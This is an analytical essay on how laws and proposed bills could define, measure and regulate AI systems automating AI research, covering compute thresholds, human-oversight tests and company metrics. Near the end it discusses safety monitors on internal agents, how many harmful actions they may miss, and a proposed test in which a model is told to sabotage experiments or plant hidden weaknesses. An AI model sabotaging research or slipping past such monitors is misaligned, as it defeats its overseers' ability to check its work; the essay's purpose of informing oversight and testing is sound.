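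The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and apply to providers wherever they are based. A Code of Practice, published a month earlier, sets out how companies that sign it can comply. Unlike SB 53, the Code explicitly lists the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that a signatory's report on a model must also describe any use of it "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" and outline how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

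A regulator would learn more about AI research automation from those two items than from anything SB 53 specifically requires. But Kwon and Casper point out that the report is due only when a company places a model on the market. For a model the company keeps to itself, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of its safety processes, though they should also hear about serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches.

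When duties under the EU AI Act begin depends largely on what "placing on the market" means. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model joined to the software and permissions it needs to do things. The Act applies to a system once the provider puts it into service, which includes supply "for own use in the Union". An AI research agent at work in a company's European office therefore seems to be covered. For general-purpose models, however, the Act refers only to placing on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. On a literal reading, the duties on general-purpose models would not start until release.

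To determine whether a model used internally counts as placed on the market, Pistillo relies mainly on Recital 97, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Almost every research agent would meet that condition, because a model can do little research without tools and access to computers. European Commission guidelines also give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market.

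But the same recital exempts a model used only for a company's internal work, if that work is not essential to providing products or services to customers and does not affect anyone's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, though a company's lawyers would probably raise it first. Regulators could reply that building the next commercial model is essential to the company's product. That argument is good when an agent writes training code for a model the company will sell, but weaker if the company never intends to sell the model.

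The research exemption in Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A general model that also serves customers has more than one purpose, so it stays within the Act. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that a company trains only to do AI research, because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research and the Act defines neither.

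Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific and product-oriented research from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which separates them by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, building a deliberately flawed model to study how it fails would be scientific, and making more efficient use of a company's chips would be product-oriented. Scale is an unconvincing test because, as Pistillo concedes, particle physics at CERN is both scientific and enormous. Purpose is a better guide, although a company may not know when it starts work on a new learning method whether the method will end up in its next product.

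Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it enters service. If model A helps to build model B, the work on B is exempt, but on Pistillo's reading the use of A is not. That reading would give European regulators some power over recursive self-improvement, but a company that ran its agents in the United States and kept their output from its European staff could still argue that the Act did not apply until release. Pistillo's interpretation is reasonable but unsettled, so a drafter should not count on the Act to cover internal research.

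### Three gaps in the present rules

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that these laws share. The first is unclear scope. SB 53 and RAISE both refer to using a model "extensively" inside a company, but neither specifies whether that depends on the length of use, its volume or how far the company relies on the results. The word matters less in California than their paper suggests, because it affects when a company's framework must provide for a review of safety measures, while the duty to send summaries covers internal use of any extent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, so New York could clarify the term. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power.

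Compliance tests also tend to assess a model at a single point in time, while an internal model keeps changing. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it every day on its own code and connect it to new tools in February. By March the model could be far more capable, even if each change was too small to count under the company's own criteria. In principle, the EU Code handles this better, because it ties new evaluations to changes in computing power or in the tools a model can use. But a company has to update its safety case only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the changes have materially undermined it, and the company makes that judgement.

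The last gap, and the most serious for AI research automation, is that regulators depend on the developer for nearly everything they know. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying data, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit detailed protocols before testing begins. They also worry that officials may not know which companies to question. RAISE addresses this by requiring large developers to register, but few companies train models at this scale, so the models are probably harder to find than the companies.

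Employees could fill part of the gap, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who works alongside research agents has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has gone further than the other states by requiring annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so they may learn little about automation if the framework hardly mentions it.

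*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that would let outsiders judge how a company uses its internal models, such as how long agents work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews. None of the four laws specifically requires companies to disclose either. The table shows what information each law obtains on several of the paper's items and on AI's effect on the pace of progress.

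| Fact | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company manages risk from internal use | Published | Published | Published | High-level description to regulators |
| Results of internal-use risk assessments | Confidential summary, every three months or on the developer's schedule | Confidential summary, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Regular summary to the state | In the model report, once the model is on the market |
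| Serious incidents with internal models | Within 15 days, if they meet the definition | Within 72 hours, if they meet the definition | Within 72 hours, if they meet the definition | Yes, including unreleased models |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Only if a risk summary mentions them | Only if a risk summary mentions them | Only if a risk summary mentions them | Only if internal use counts as placing on the market |
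| Use of a model to build other models | No | No | No | In the model report, once the model is on the market |
| Share of computing power used by internal models | No | No | No | No |
| How long agents work without human direction | No | No | No | No |
| Share of training changes that an expert reviews | No | No | No | No |
| Effect of AI on the pace of progress | No | No | No | No |

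## Defining the activity to be regulated

No American law yet requires companies to report how they use their AI models to build new ones. A statute that did would have to define that use, which could include anything from code completion to agents that work overnight. Every frontier developer already automates some of its research, and none is known to have automated all of it, so a drafter who wants to regulate something in between has to specify how much automation the law covers.

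Five cases are useful for testing one.

- An engineer asks a coding agent to change some training software, reads the result and accepts it.
- A program tries hundreds of combinations of training settings, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data, and keeps the best. Engineers call this hyperparameter search, and they were doing it long before language models could write code.
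- A model writes problems and worked answers that its successor will train on.
- Agents run experiments overnight and merge the successful changes into the company's shared code. In the morning, a person checks a sample of them.
- Agents prepare a whole training run, including the data, code and settings. A manager approves it without reading the plan.

Few people would want a law to stop the first two. The unread approval is close to what supporters of a ban worry about, and a law could reasonably include or exclude the other two cases.

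### Training compute and spending

The simplest approach is to define which companies are covered and leave the activity undefined. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

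Because the second condition counts spending, the blueprint would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, which is exempt from most of California's law. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover such a laboratory, since it applies to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, according to Politico's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (2026). The Frontier Act sets a 10^26 threshold for its basic reporting duties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

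ARI's test also has a gap. The blueprint counts money spent on training, and running agents arguably isn't training. A company that trained a very large model two years ago and now spends $90 million a year on training would therefore fall outside the test, even if research agents used most of its chips. A small company that rents another developer's model to redesign its own would also fall outside it.

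The compute threshold also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take a third of that in a year and a tenth in about 25 months. At the tenfold annual rate that Cunningham and colleagues also list, the drop to a tenth takes one year. Successful automation would speed this up, so the threshold would become outdated fastest in the situation the law was written for. ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

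Even so, an outsider can check both numbers against compute logs and accounts, which is a large advantage. But a developer test cannot distinguish one use of AI from another, so it counts all five cases at a covered company and none of them elsewhere.

### What the model can do

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. Among other things, the bill would require developers to report, within seven days, evidence that a model can "materially accelerate or automate" the research, development, evaluation, engineering or improvement of advanced AI. This wording seems broad, and the bill doesn't define "materially", so a tool that saves engineers a tenth of their time might qualify.

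The same clause also requires the model to have shown the ability "when unprompted", which narrows it a great deal. Research agents nearly always start from a goal that somebody typed, so on a literal reading the clause would exclude most of the automation now under way at frontier developers, and a company could avoid it for almost any project by giving the model a one-line instruction. A court might instead read "unprompted" to mean that nobody had told the model to do AI research in particular. Nothing in the bill settles which reading is correct.

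The developer must also know, or reasonably believe, that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety. A company that sincerely considers its automation harmless would not have to report it. This is an odd condition for a reporting law, because the purpose of reporting is to let someone other than the developer judge the risk.

The bill leaves the choice of models to the Secretary of Commerce, who would set "capability or other thresholds" within 180 days. The bill's definition of artificial intelligence includes any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. That arguably describes hyperparameter search programs, which only the Secretary's choice of models would exclude.

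Company safety frameworks have more concrete tests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" level for self-improvement at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, with 2024 as the baseline. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had a level for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team working on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. A company can try to test for these abilities before it uses a model.

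But a threshold based on what a model can do doesn't show how the model is used. A model that could replace a research team might be used only to answer customers, while thousands of copies of a weaker model ran most of a company's experiments. And once a company has one model above the threshold, its later models will probably be above it too, so the threshold will give a regulator no new information.

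### How much people take part

Most proposals for a ban define the banned activity by the absence of human involvement. Khanna's planned bill would apply to AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input", according to Common Dreams' paraphrase of his CNBC interview. Stan, who had not seen the bill, describes models that improve themselves recursively or change their own controls "on their own". Neither phrase is statutory text. Khanna has described the target as AI "that isn't being trained anymore by human beings", and said that nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Casar said that his bill with Sanders would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans", according to a press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

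The phrase "without human input" doesn't specify whether the input is to a whole project or to a single step. If a ban using the phrase applied to whole projects, it could permit the most automated laboratory in the world, because people still bought the chips and chose the goal, and even a manager who signs a plan without reading it has supplied input. If it applied to single steps, it could forbid hyperparameter search, a technique taught in introductory courses, because once a person starts the search, the program picks and tests every setting on its own.

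In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a stronger rule, under which an AI system would need both explicit approval and assistance from people before it copied or improved itself. Requiring assistance means that people must do more than sign off, but the rule does not specify how much more. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval are still unclear.

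Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approval of AI-written work is meaningless if the person approving it does not understand it. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research the models drive. Under their standard, the people responsible for a piece of research must be able to explain it without AI assistance. They would have to know its design and behaviour thoroughly, but would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, which the field understands poorly. This exception is sensible because without it no neural network would pass, including those that people built entirely by hand.

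The most usable wording so far is in ARI's blueprint, which lists conditions for meaningful human oversight:

- people can intervene, and do, before an AI system's outputs enter the wider research;
- the volume and speed of those outputs leave the supervisor able to assess each distinct action;
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- the review procedures give people material control over the decisions.

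Because of the words "and do", a manager who has the power to reject training runs but approves every one without reading it would fail, even if they signed the form.

The second condition is harder to apply. Suppose agents merge 300 changes in a night and a careful review of each takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours. A reviewer who checks a random 5 per cent needs two and a half hours, but has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing any particular bad change. If there are ten bad changes, the chance of finding at least one is about 40 per cent. Read literally, the condition rules out sampling, since nobody can assess each action. But ARI also wants companies to report what share of autonomous outputs a person examined, so it evidently expects sampling. A report can include both the condition and the share examined, but a ban would require somebody to decide whether 5 per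 cent is enough.

### The share of work automated

Defining the activity by the share of work that AI automates avoids the question of who signed each piece of work. Clymer and colleagues convened 20 experts for a two-day workshop, where they settled on a definition of the point at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A company has reached this point when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers.

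The comparison is clever because it measures agents and people in the same unit. But no company will dismiss half its staff to test it, so a regulator would have to rely on the company's guess. In any case, the workshop's thresholds were "communication tools, not triggers for action".

ARI would measure the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. This share can be checked against logs, and a person's nominal sign-off does not lower it. But computing power is a poor guide to how much judgement has been automated. A hyperparameter search that makes 200 trial runs, each a thousandth the size of the final run, uses 20 per cent as much computing power as the final run but replaces very little judgement. An agent that designs a better training method might replace much more judgement while using almost no computing power.

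Anthropic's figures show how much the measured share of automated research depends on the definition of automation. Bodkin and colleagues report that in August 2026, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work. A legal threshold of 50 per cent would therefore have been crossed under the broader definition but not the narrower one.

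Shares of tasks are also easy to manipulate. If agents do 60 of 100 tasks and the company splits each of the other 40 in two, the automated share falls from 60 per cent to 43 per cent, even though the research has not changed.

### The resulting rate of progress

The last approach is based on how fast models improve, regardless of how the work gets done. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold at AI that can compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework put its "Critical" level much higher. A model could reach that level either by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or by serving as an agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist.

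Clymer and colleagues set their higher threshold at agents that can quickly (for example, within a year) reach capabilities sufficient to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would need to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues add that agents may never reach this threshold.

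Rate tests come closest to measuring what people fear, and a company can't get around them by having a person sign off on the work, but they lack a clear baseline. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold if the same baseline applied. Whether it meets Anthropic's threshold depends on how the company's pace in 2025 compared with its 2018 to 2024 average. If the 2025 pace was already 1.5 times that average, doubling it would bring it to three times the average.

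Another difficulty is that a rule based only on speed would ignore what caused the increase. A developer could double its pace with a large new data centre or an excellent human idea, and the rule would count this as automation. In METR's estimate, the total gain reached a twofold threshold, but the share attributed to AI would, by simple addition, have raised the pace to only 1.8 times the earlier rate. METR's plausible range for the total includes values above and below the threshold.

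Rates are visible only afterwards, too. To show that an acceleration lasted for several months, one has to wait several months.

### The five cases compared

The table assumes a company above both of ARI's thresholds. The capability column follows the wording of the AI Incident Reporting Act and assumes the other conditions in its clause are met. The human-input column uses the test news outlets have reported for Khanna's bill.

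| Case | Compute and spending | Model capability | Human input | Share of work | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, engineer reads the output | Covered | Doubtful, because the engineer prompted it | Not covered | Adds to the share | Not covered by itself |
| Hyperparameter search | Covered | Not covered unless the Secretary designates the program | Covered if only the search counts, not if its set-up does | Adds a lot by computing power, little by labour | Not covered by itself |
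| Model writes its successor's training data | Covered | Doubtful, because somebody requested the data | Not covered if a person commissions the data | Adds to the share | Not covered by itself |
| Overnight experiments, sampled review | Covered | Covered if choosing the next experiment counts as unprompted | Unclear, because nobody sees most of the changes | Adds a lot | Not covered by itself |
| Training run, approved unread | Covered | Covered on the same reading | Not covered, because the signature is input | Adds a lot | Not covered by itself |

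The results in the human-input column are nearly the reverse of what they should be. The test covers the search, which few people worry about, on one possible reading, and it misses the training run that nobody read on any ordinary reading. Replacing "input" with ARI's conditions would reverse the result in the last row but not the first.

Looking at activities one at a time can miss faults that training data passes from one model to the next, even when a person requested and filtered the data. An employee who generates a thousand practice environments, as in Toner and colleagues' example, could not inspect them all closely. A drafter who wants to cover this route has to name it, because none of the general phrases reliably includes it.

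### What AI researchers think of red lines

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether there should be a line at all. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, nine were academics, and the others came from nonprofits and other companies. Seven were recruited through their publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. The interviewers asked first how AI might speed up research, then what companies would do with such systems, and finally about risks and remedies.

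According to the paper's abstract, 20 of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bodkin and colleagues read one of its charts as showing that 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Either figure is a majority, but the participants may not all have been rating the same thing. The interviewers defined the technology as AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which was deliberately looser than an earlier definition that required it to substitute for any remote research worker. Coding assistants arguably met the looser definition already, so some participants may have been rating tools they already had and others a fully automated laboratory.

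In 18 transcripts, participants said automation would amplify other risks, and in 17 they feared that regulation and human understanding would not keep up. Sixteen transcripts also contained technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release research-capable models, half expected companies to keep them internal, which is a reason not to define the regulated activity by release.

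The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Participants were split on whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher described the main one: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that motivated it. A benchmark score is easy to enforce but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the concern but is very hard to measure.

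Some people in the study doubted that anyone could verify compliance with red lines. One frontier company researcher called the prospect "a nightmare". Another complaint was that self-improvement could include compiler optimisation, the routine process by which software makes other software run faster. The other concern was timing, because a red line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. A former frontier company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which was about as strong an argument for them as any in the study.

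According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency-based measures. Five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds, often before the interviewer raised the comparison. These findings are compatible because a participant can want both, but the smaller number better indicates how many would choose transparency over thresholds.

The sample was not random, and most of the people invited did not take part. One author developed the coding scheme alone, and Claude classified the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also predate the events of 2026. The proportions therefore cannot safely be generalised, but the participants' reasons hold up well, and their complaint about compilers describes the same problem as the one with hyperparameters.

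### Definitions for disclosure and for prohibition

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 automated experiments a month and a definition wrongly includes 2 per cent of them. A disclosure duty would add 200 unnecessary entries to the company's report, whereas a prohibition would force it to stop 200 harmless experiments or expose its staff to penalties.

A disclosure duty can therefore use a broad definition, and probably needs one. The greater risk is leaving something out, because a regulator who never hears of a new practice doesn't know to ask about it. Compute and spending can determine which companies report. The regulated activity can then be any use of AI to accelerate AI research, which is how Fist and colleagues define the automation of AI research. Companies would report the share of computing power used autonomously and the extent of human review, so neither measure would need a threshold.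 Capability and rate tests are better suited to triggering an extra notice between regular reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act could require such notices if its sponsors removed "when unprompted" and the condition about the developer's own beliefs.

Most of the five would not work as the basis for a prohibition. A ban based on compute or spending alone would stop a large company from using AI in research at all. A capability test would outlaw models for skills that also make them useful to ordinary programmers. Shares and rates are measured across the whole company, so an engineer starting an experiment cannot know whether it will take the total from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent. A regulator could use them to justify an order to a company after a formal finding, but they would be unfair as a rule for individuals. This unfairness matters because criminal penalties are planned for Khanna's bill.

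The remaining option is to define the activity by human participation, provided that the law ties this to a particular act. For example, the law could prohibit starting a training run above a set size unless a responsible person has examined and understood the plan and had the time and authority to refuse it. Code review, hyperparameter search and overnight experiments would remain lawful unless their results went into a large run without that examination. A manager who approved a run without reading the plan would be in breach. The rule would protect oversight but do little to limit speed, since a company whose staff read everything could still advance very quickly. Its value would also depend on whether an inspector could disprove a manager's false claim to have read the plan.

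## Choosing what developers must measure

Even if a reporting duty covers any use of AI to speed up AI research, companies still need to know what to count. A laboratory can look almost fully automated when measured by lines of code but barely automated when measured by decisions about what to study. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 measures, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures for several of them.

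Chan and colleagues wanted to know how much of the research AI does, whether progress is speeding up, and how large the "oversight gap" is, which is the difference between the oversight the research needs and what it gets. Most published figures measure how much work AI does. These are the easiest for companies to collect, but a regulator can learn little about danger from them alone.

### Share of code written by AI

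To compute this share, a company divides the lines of code it attributes to AI by all the lines added to its shared codebase over some period. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was more than 80 per cent. The share depends heavily on which code is counted, and Anthropic's leaders have also put it at 90 per cent or more by including scripts and experimental code. Anthropic acknowledges errors even in the lower figure, because its software fails to credit Claude with some lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include files that no person wrote by hand either.

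Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim by Amodei on the same grounds. Redwood estimated that AI was then writing about half of the lines merged across the company, but probably closer to 90 per cent of all code that had any use, including scripts run only once.

If every company labelled AI-written lines in the same way, an outsider could check the share of code written by AI against the codebase's history, but the result would be of little use. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share also already exceeds 80 per cent, so it has little room to rise even if AI takes over much more of the research.

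### Agent use and the time left for review

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation in mid-August. The company adds up how long its agents run, converts the total to eight-hour days and divides by the time people work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

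Agent-hours are a poor measure of output. An agent can spend an hour waiting for an experiment to finish. A faster model could also do the same work in less time, so agent-hours could fall as automation advances. The dollar figure would fall if OpenAI cut its prices. But agent-hours show roughly how much activity people have to supervise, and an inspector could recompute them from the company's logs.

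Suppose 200 researchers each work eight hours a day at OpenAI's ratio. Together they work 1,600 hours and direct 4,960 agent-hours a day. If each researcher spends one of those hours on review, they have about 2.4 minutes to review each agent-hour. Even if they did nothing but review, they would have about 19 minutes.

This gives an inspector a reason to ask what "reviewed" means, but it doesn't prove that anyone is negligent, since some agent-hours produce nothing that needs reading and software can screen the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring actual review time with software that sorts the activity on each researcher's screen into categories. Staff may reasonably object, and the software cannot tell whether someone is reading carefully or has just left a window open.

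They would also have companies list what agents may do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Companies already set these permissions, so listing them takes little work. However, the list would only record the official policy, and companies may be less strict in practice.

Anthropic relies heavily on automated monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People see about 50 of these, or one for every 100,000 agent-hours if the 30,000 agents run around the clock. Engineers also see some of the agents'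 work when they routinely review code.

The blocking rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the monitor misses. One in 47,000 comes to roughly 21,000 blocked decisions in August. If none of these was a false alarm, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of the actions it should block missed about 2,400, and one that catches 10 per cent missed about 190,000. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this by building a sealed copy of the company's research systems, instructing a model to sabotage experiments or plant hidden weaknesses there, and recording how often the monitoring catches it. Such a test cannot show how often models would try this unprompted, but without it a low blocking rate could mean either well-behaved agents or a weak monitor.

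### Computing power and spending

Computing power is the best candidate for an auditable measure. Companies track the use of their chips closely because chips are expensive and large training runs take months to plan. Chan and colleagues would divide computing power among training, evaluation, experiments, agents working inside the company and serving customers. If the share used by internal agents rises relative to the share serving customers, the company is probably automating more of its research. Comparing the two shares helps to distinguish automation from ordinary growth.

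Regulators should define the categories carefully. Suppose an agent uses 10 chip-hours to plan a set of experiments that then take 990. Autonomous work accounts for 1 per cent of the total if only the agent's planning counts, and for all of it if the experiments count too. A rule should require both figures. Regulators should also expect developers to resist, since competitors could learn a good deal from these numbers, and in 2024 many frontier developers stopped publishing how much computing power they use for initial training.

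A simpler figure is capital's share of research spending, which is the cost of computing power for research divided by total research spending, including staff. Any accountant could check it, but it can easily mislead. A company that spends $9 billion on computing power and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 90 per cent. If it replaces half of the researchers with agents that cost the same, the share rises to 95 per cent. If it keeps all its researchers and doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share also rises to about 95 per cent, without any automation.

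Headcount could understate automation, because it may not fall as AI takes over researchers' work. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable just before full automation, when the few tasks left to them limit the pace of everything else. A company could therefore keep hiring researchers until it no longer needs any.

The share of computing power used for safety research can also show whether that research is keeping up. Anthropic reported that in one week of July, safety received about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for all AI research and about 12 per cent of the computing power it used for AI-driven research. Safety work often needs fewer chips than training, as the company notes, so a low share does not necessarily mean neglect. A falling share over several years would be more worrying than any single figure, and a company should not choose which week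 to report.

### Task success and human intervention

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

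Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' figures are not comparable because Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no correction, while OpenAI also counts corrected tasks as successes and reports the interventions separately. Under Anthropic's definition, more than half of OpenAI's successes on the four-to-eight-hour tasks would no longer count.

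OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier labelled uncertain. If agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 10 and leave 50 in doubt, the published success rate would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. Uncertain outcomes are probably common in research, where it may take months to learn whether an idea was any good. A reporting rule should require developers to report the number of excluded tasks.

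The intervention rate may fall because the agents need less help or because people have stopped looking. Chan and colleagues' proposal for tracking defects would help to distinguish these causes. The company takes a random sample of AI-written code, analyses and training logs, records what kind of review each item received, and counts the faults found later. If interventions fall and these faults stay rare, the agents have probably improved, but if the faults become more common, people are probably missing things. This is one of the most laborious measures in the paper, because faults in an experiment's analysis can take years to emerge and reasonable people disagree on what counts as a fault.

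Anthropic has tried something similar with its automated code reviewer. The company ran the tool over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. That is useful, but people had already missed all of these bugs, and the tool would have missed about two thirds of them too.

### Rating how far AI leads the work

The finding that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development comes from a rating scale that Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person only supervises. In February, less than 1 per cent of the work was at level 4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic built the measure from internal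 records, including Slack messages, and placed none of the measured work at level 5.

The scale comes closer than lines or hours to what a legislator wants to know. Its weakness is the ratings, because Anthropic used its own models to assign tasks to levels, and the line between close direction and supervision is a matter of judgement. Work records also overrepresent what people write down. An outsider could test the ratings by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's scores. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators with that access could run this test.

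Results also depend on how a company divides research into tasks. Epoch AI found that the standard American database of occupations describes a computer scientist's work too vaguely to track automation, with entries such as analysing problems to develop solutions. Epoch's more detailed list divides the work into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the results. OpenAI used this list and found that agents still produced very little text for high-level planning.

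The amount of text AI writes is a bad measure of its influence on decisions. Advice to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the code for a project that continues can take millions of words. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a short questionnaire to the sign-off for each major decision, such as launching a large training run. Staff would state whether AI had proposed the options and whether they had adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. They may be tempted to understate AI's role, but an inspector could ask them about the specific decision.

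### Capability tests

Capability tests measure how well a model can do specific tasks under fixed conditions. The tasks might include reproducing a published paper or choosing the better of two research ideas. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the tests, so they are easier to check than nearly all the other measures discussed here. They may also give earlier warning of research automation, because a model has to be able to do the work before a company can assign it to the model.

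But the score depends on the software around the model. PostTrainBench tests how much an AI system can improve a small language model in ten hours on a single chip. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1 per cent by itself and 44.7 per cent inside Locus, a research system from the start-up Intology. The human baseline was 51.1 per cent. On an extended version of the test, with more than 4,000 chip-hours, Locus reached 51.6 per cent. A company that reported only the 34.1 per cent would be accurate but would omit about a quarter of the score the model could reach with better software. A rule should therefore require companies to report the best result they have obtained and the computing power they used to get it.

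Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average gain rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and the company warns against reading the gain as a speed-up in real training.

Chan and colleagues also recommend comparing people with AI, people without it, and AI alone on the same research tasks. If adding a person stopped improving the results, human supervision would be adding little, at least on those tasks. Such trials are expensive and need skilled volunteers, so a regulator could not expect one for every model.

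### Acceleration attributable to AI

Legislators most want to know how much AI is speeding up research. No log records this, because measuring it requires a comparison with how fast research would have gone without AI.

The easiest method is to survey staff. Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure came from a poll of 130 research employees in March 2026, and the company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how the company framed the questions. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Outside reviews also become outdated quickly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, although Anthropic had already asked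 staff about the newer Mythos Preview in the March poll.

Time saved is also a misleading measure. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but adding four years to the total research time saved would be absurd, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

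Developers could also track how fast software efficiency improves, which an outsider with the training records could check. But this rate includes gains from human ideas and better data, so it does not isolate AI's contribution.

Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, even though Claude led a quarter of the work and took a substantial part in more than 90 per cent. There is no contradiction. Under Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up a share a of a sequential process by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by:

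1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

If 80 per cent of the process runs ten times faster and the other 20 per cent takes as long as before, the whole process runs about 3.6 times faster (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08)). Even if the automated part took no time, the whole process would run only five times faster.

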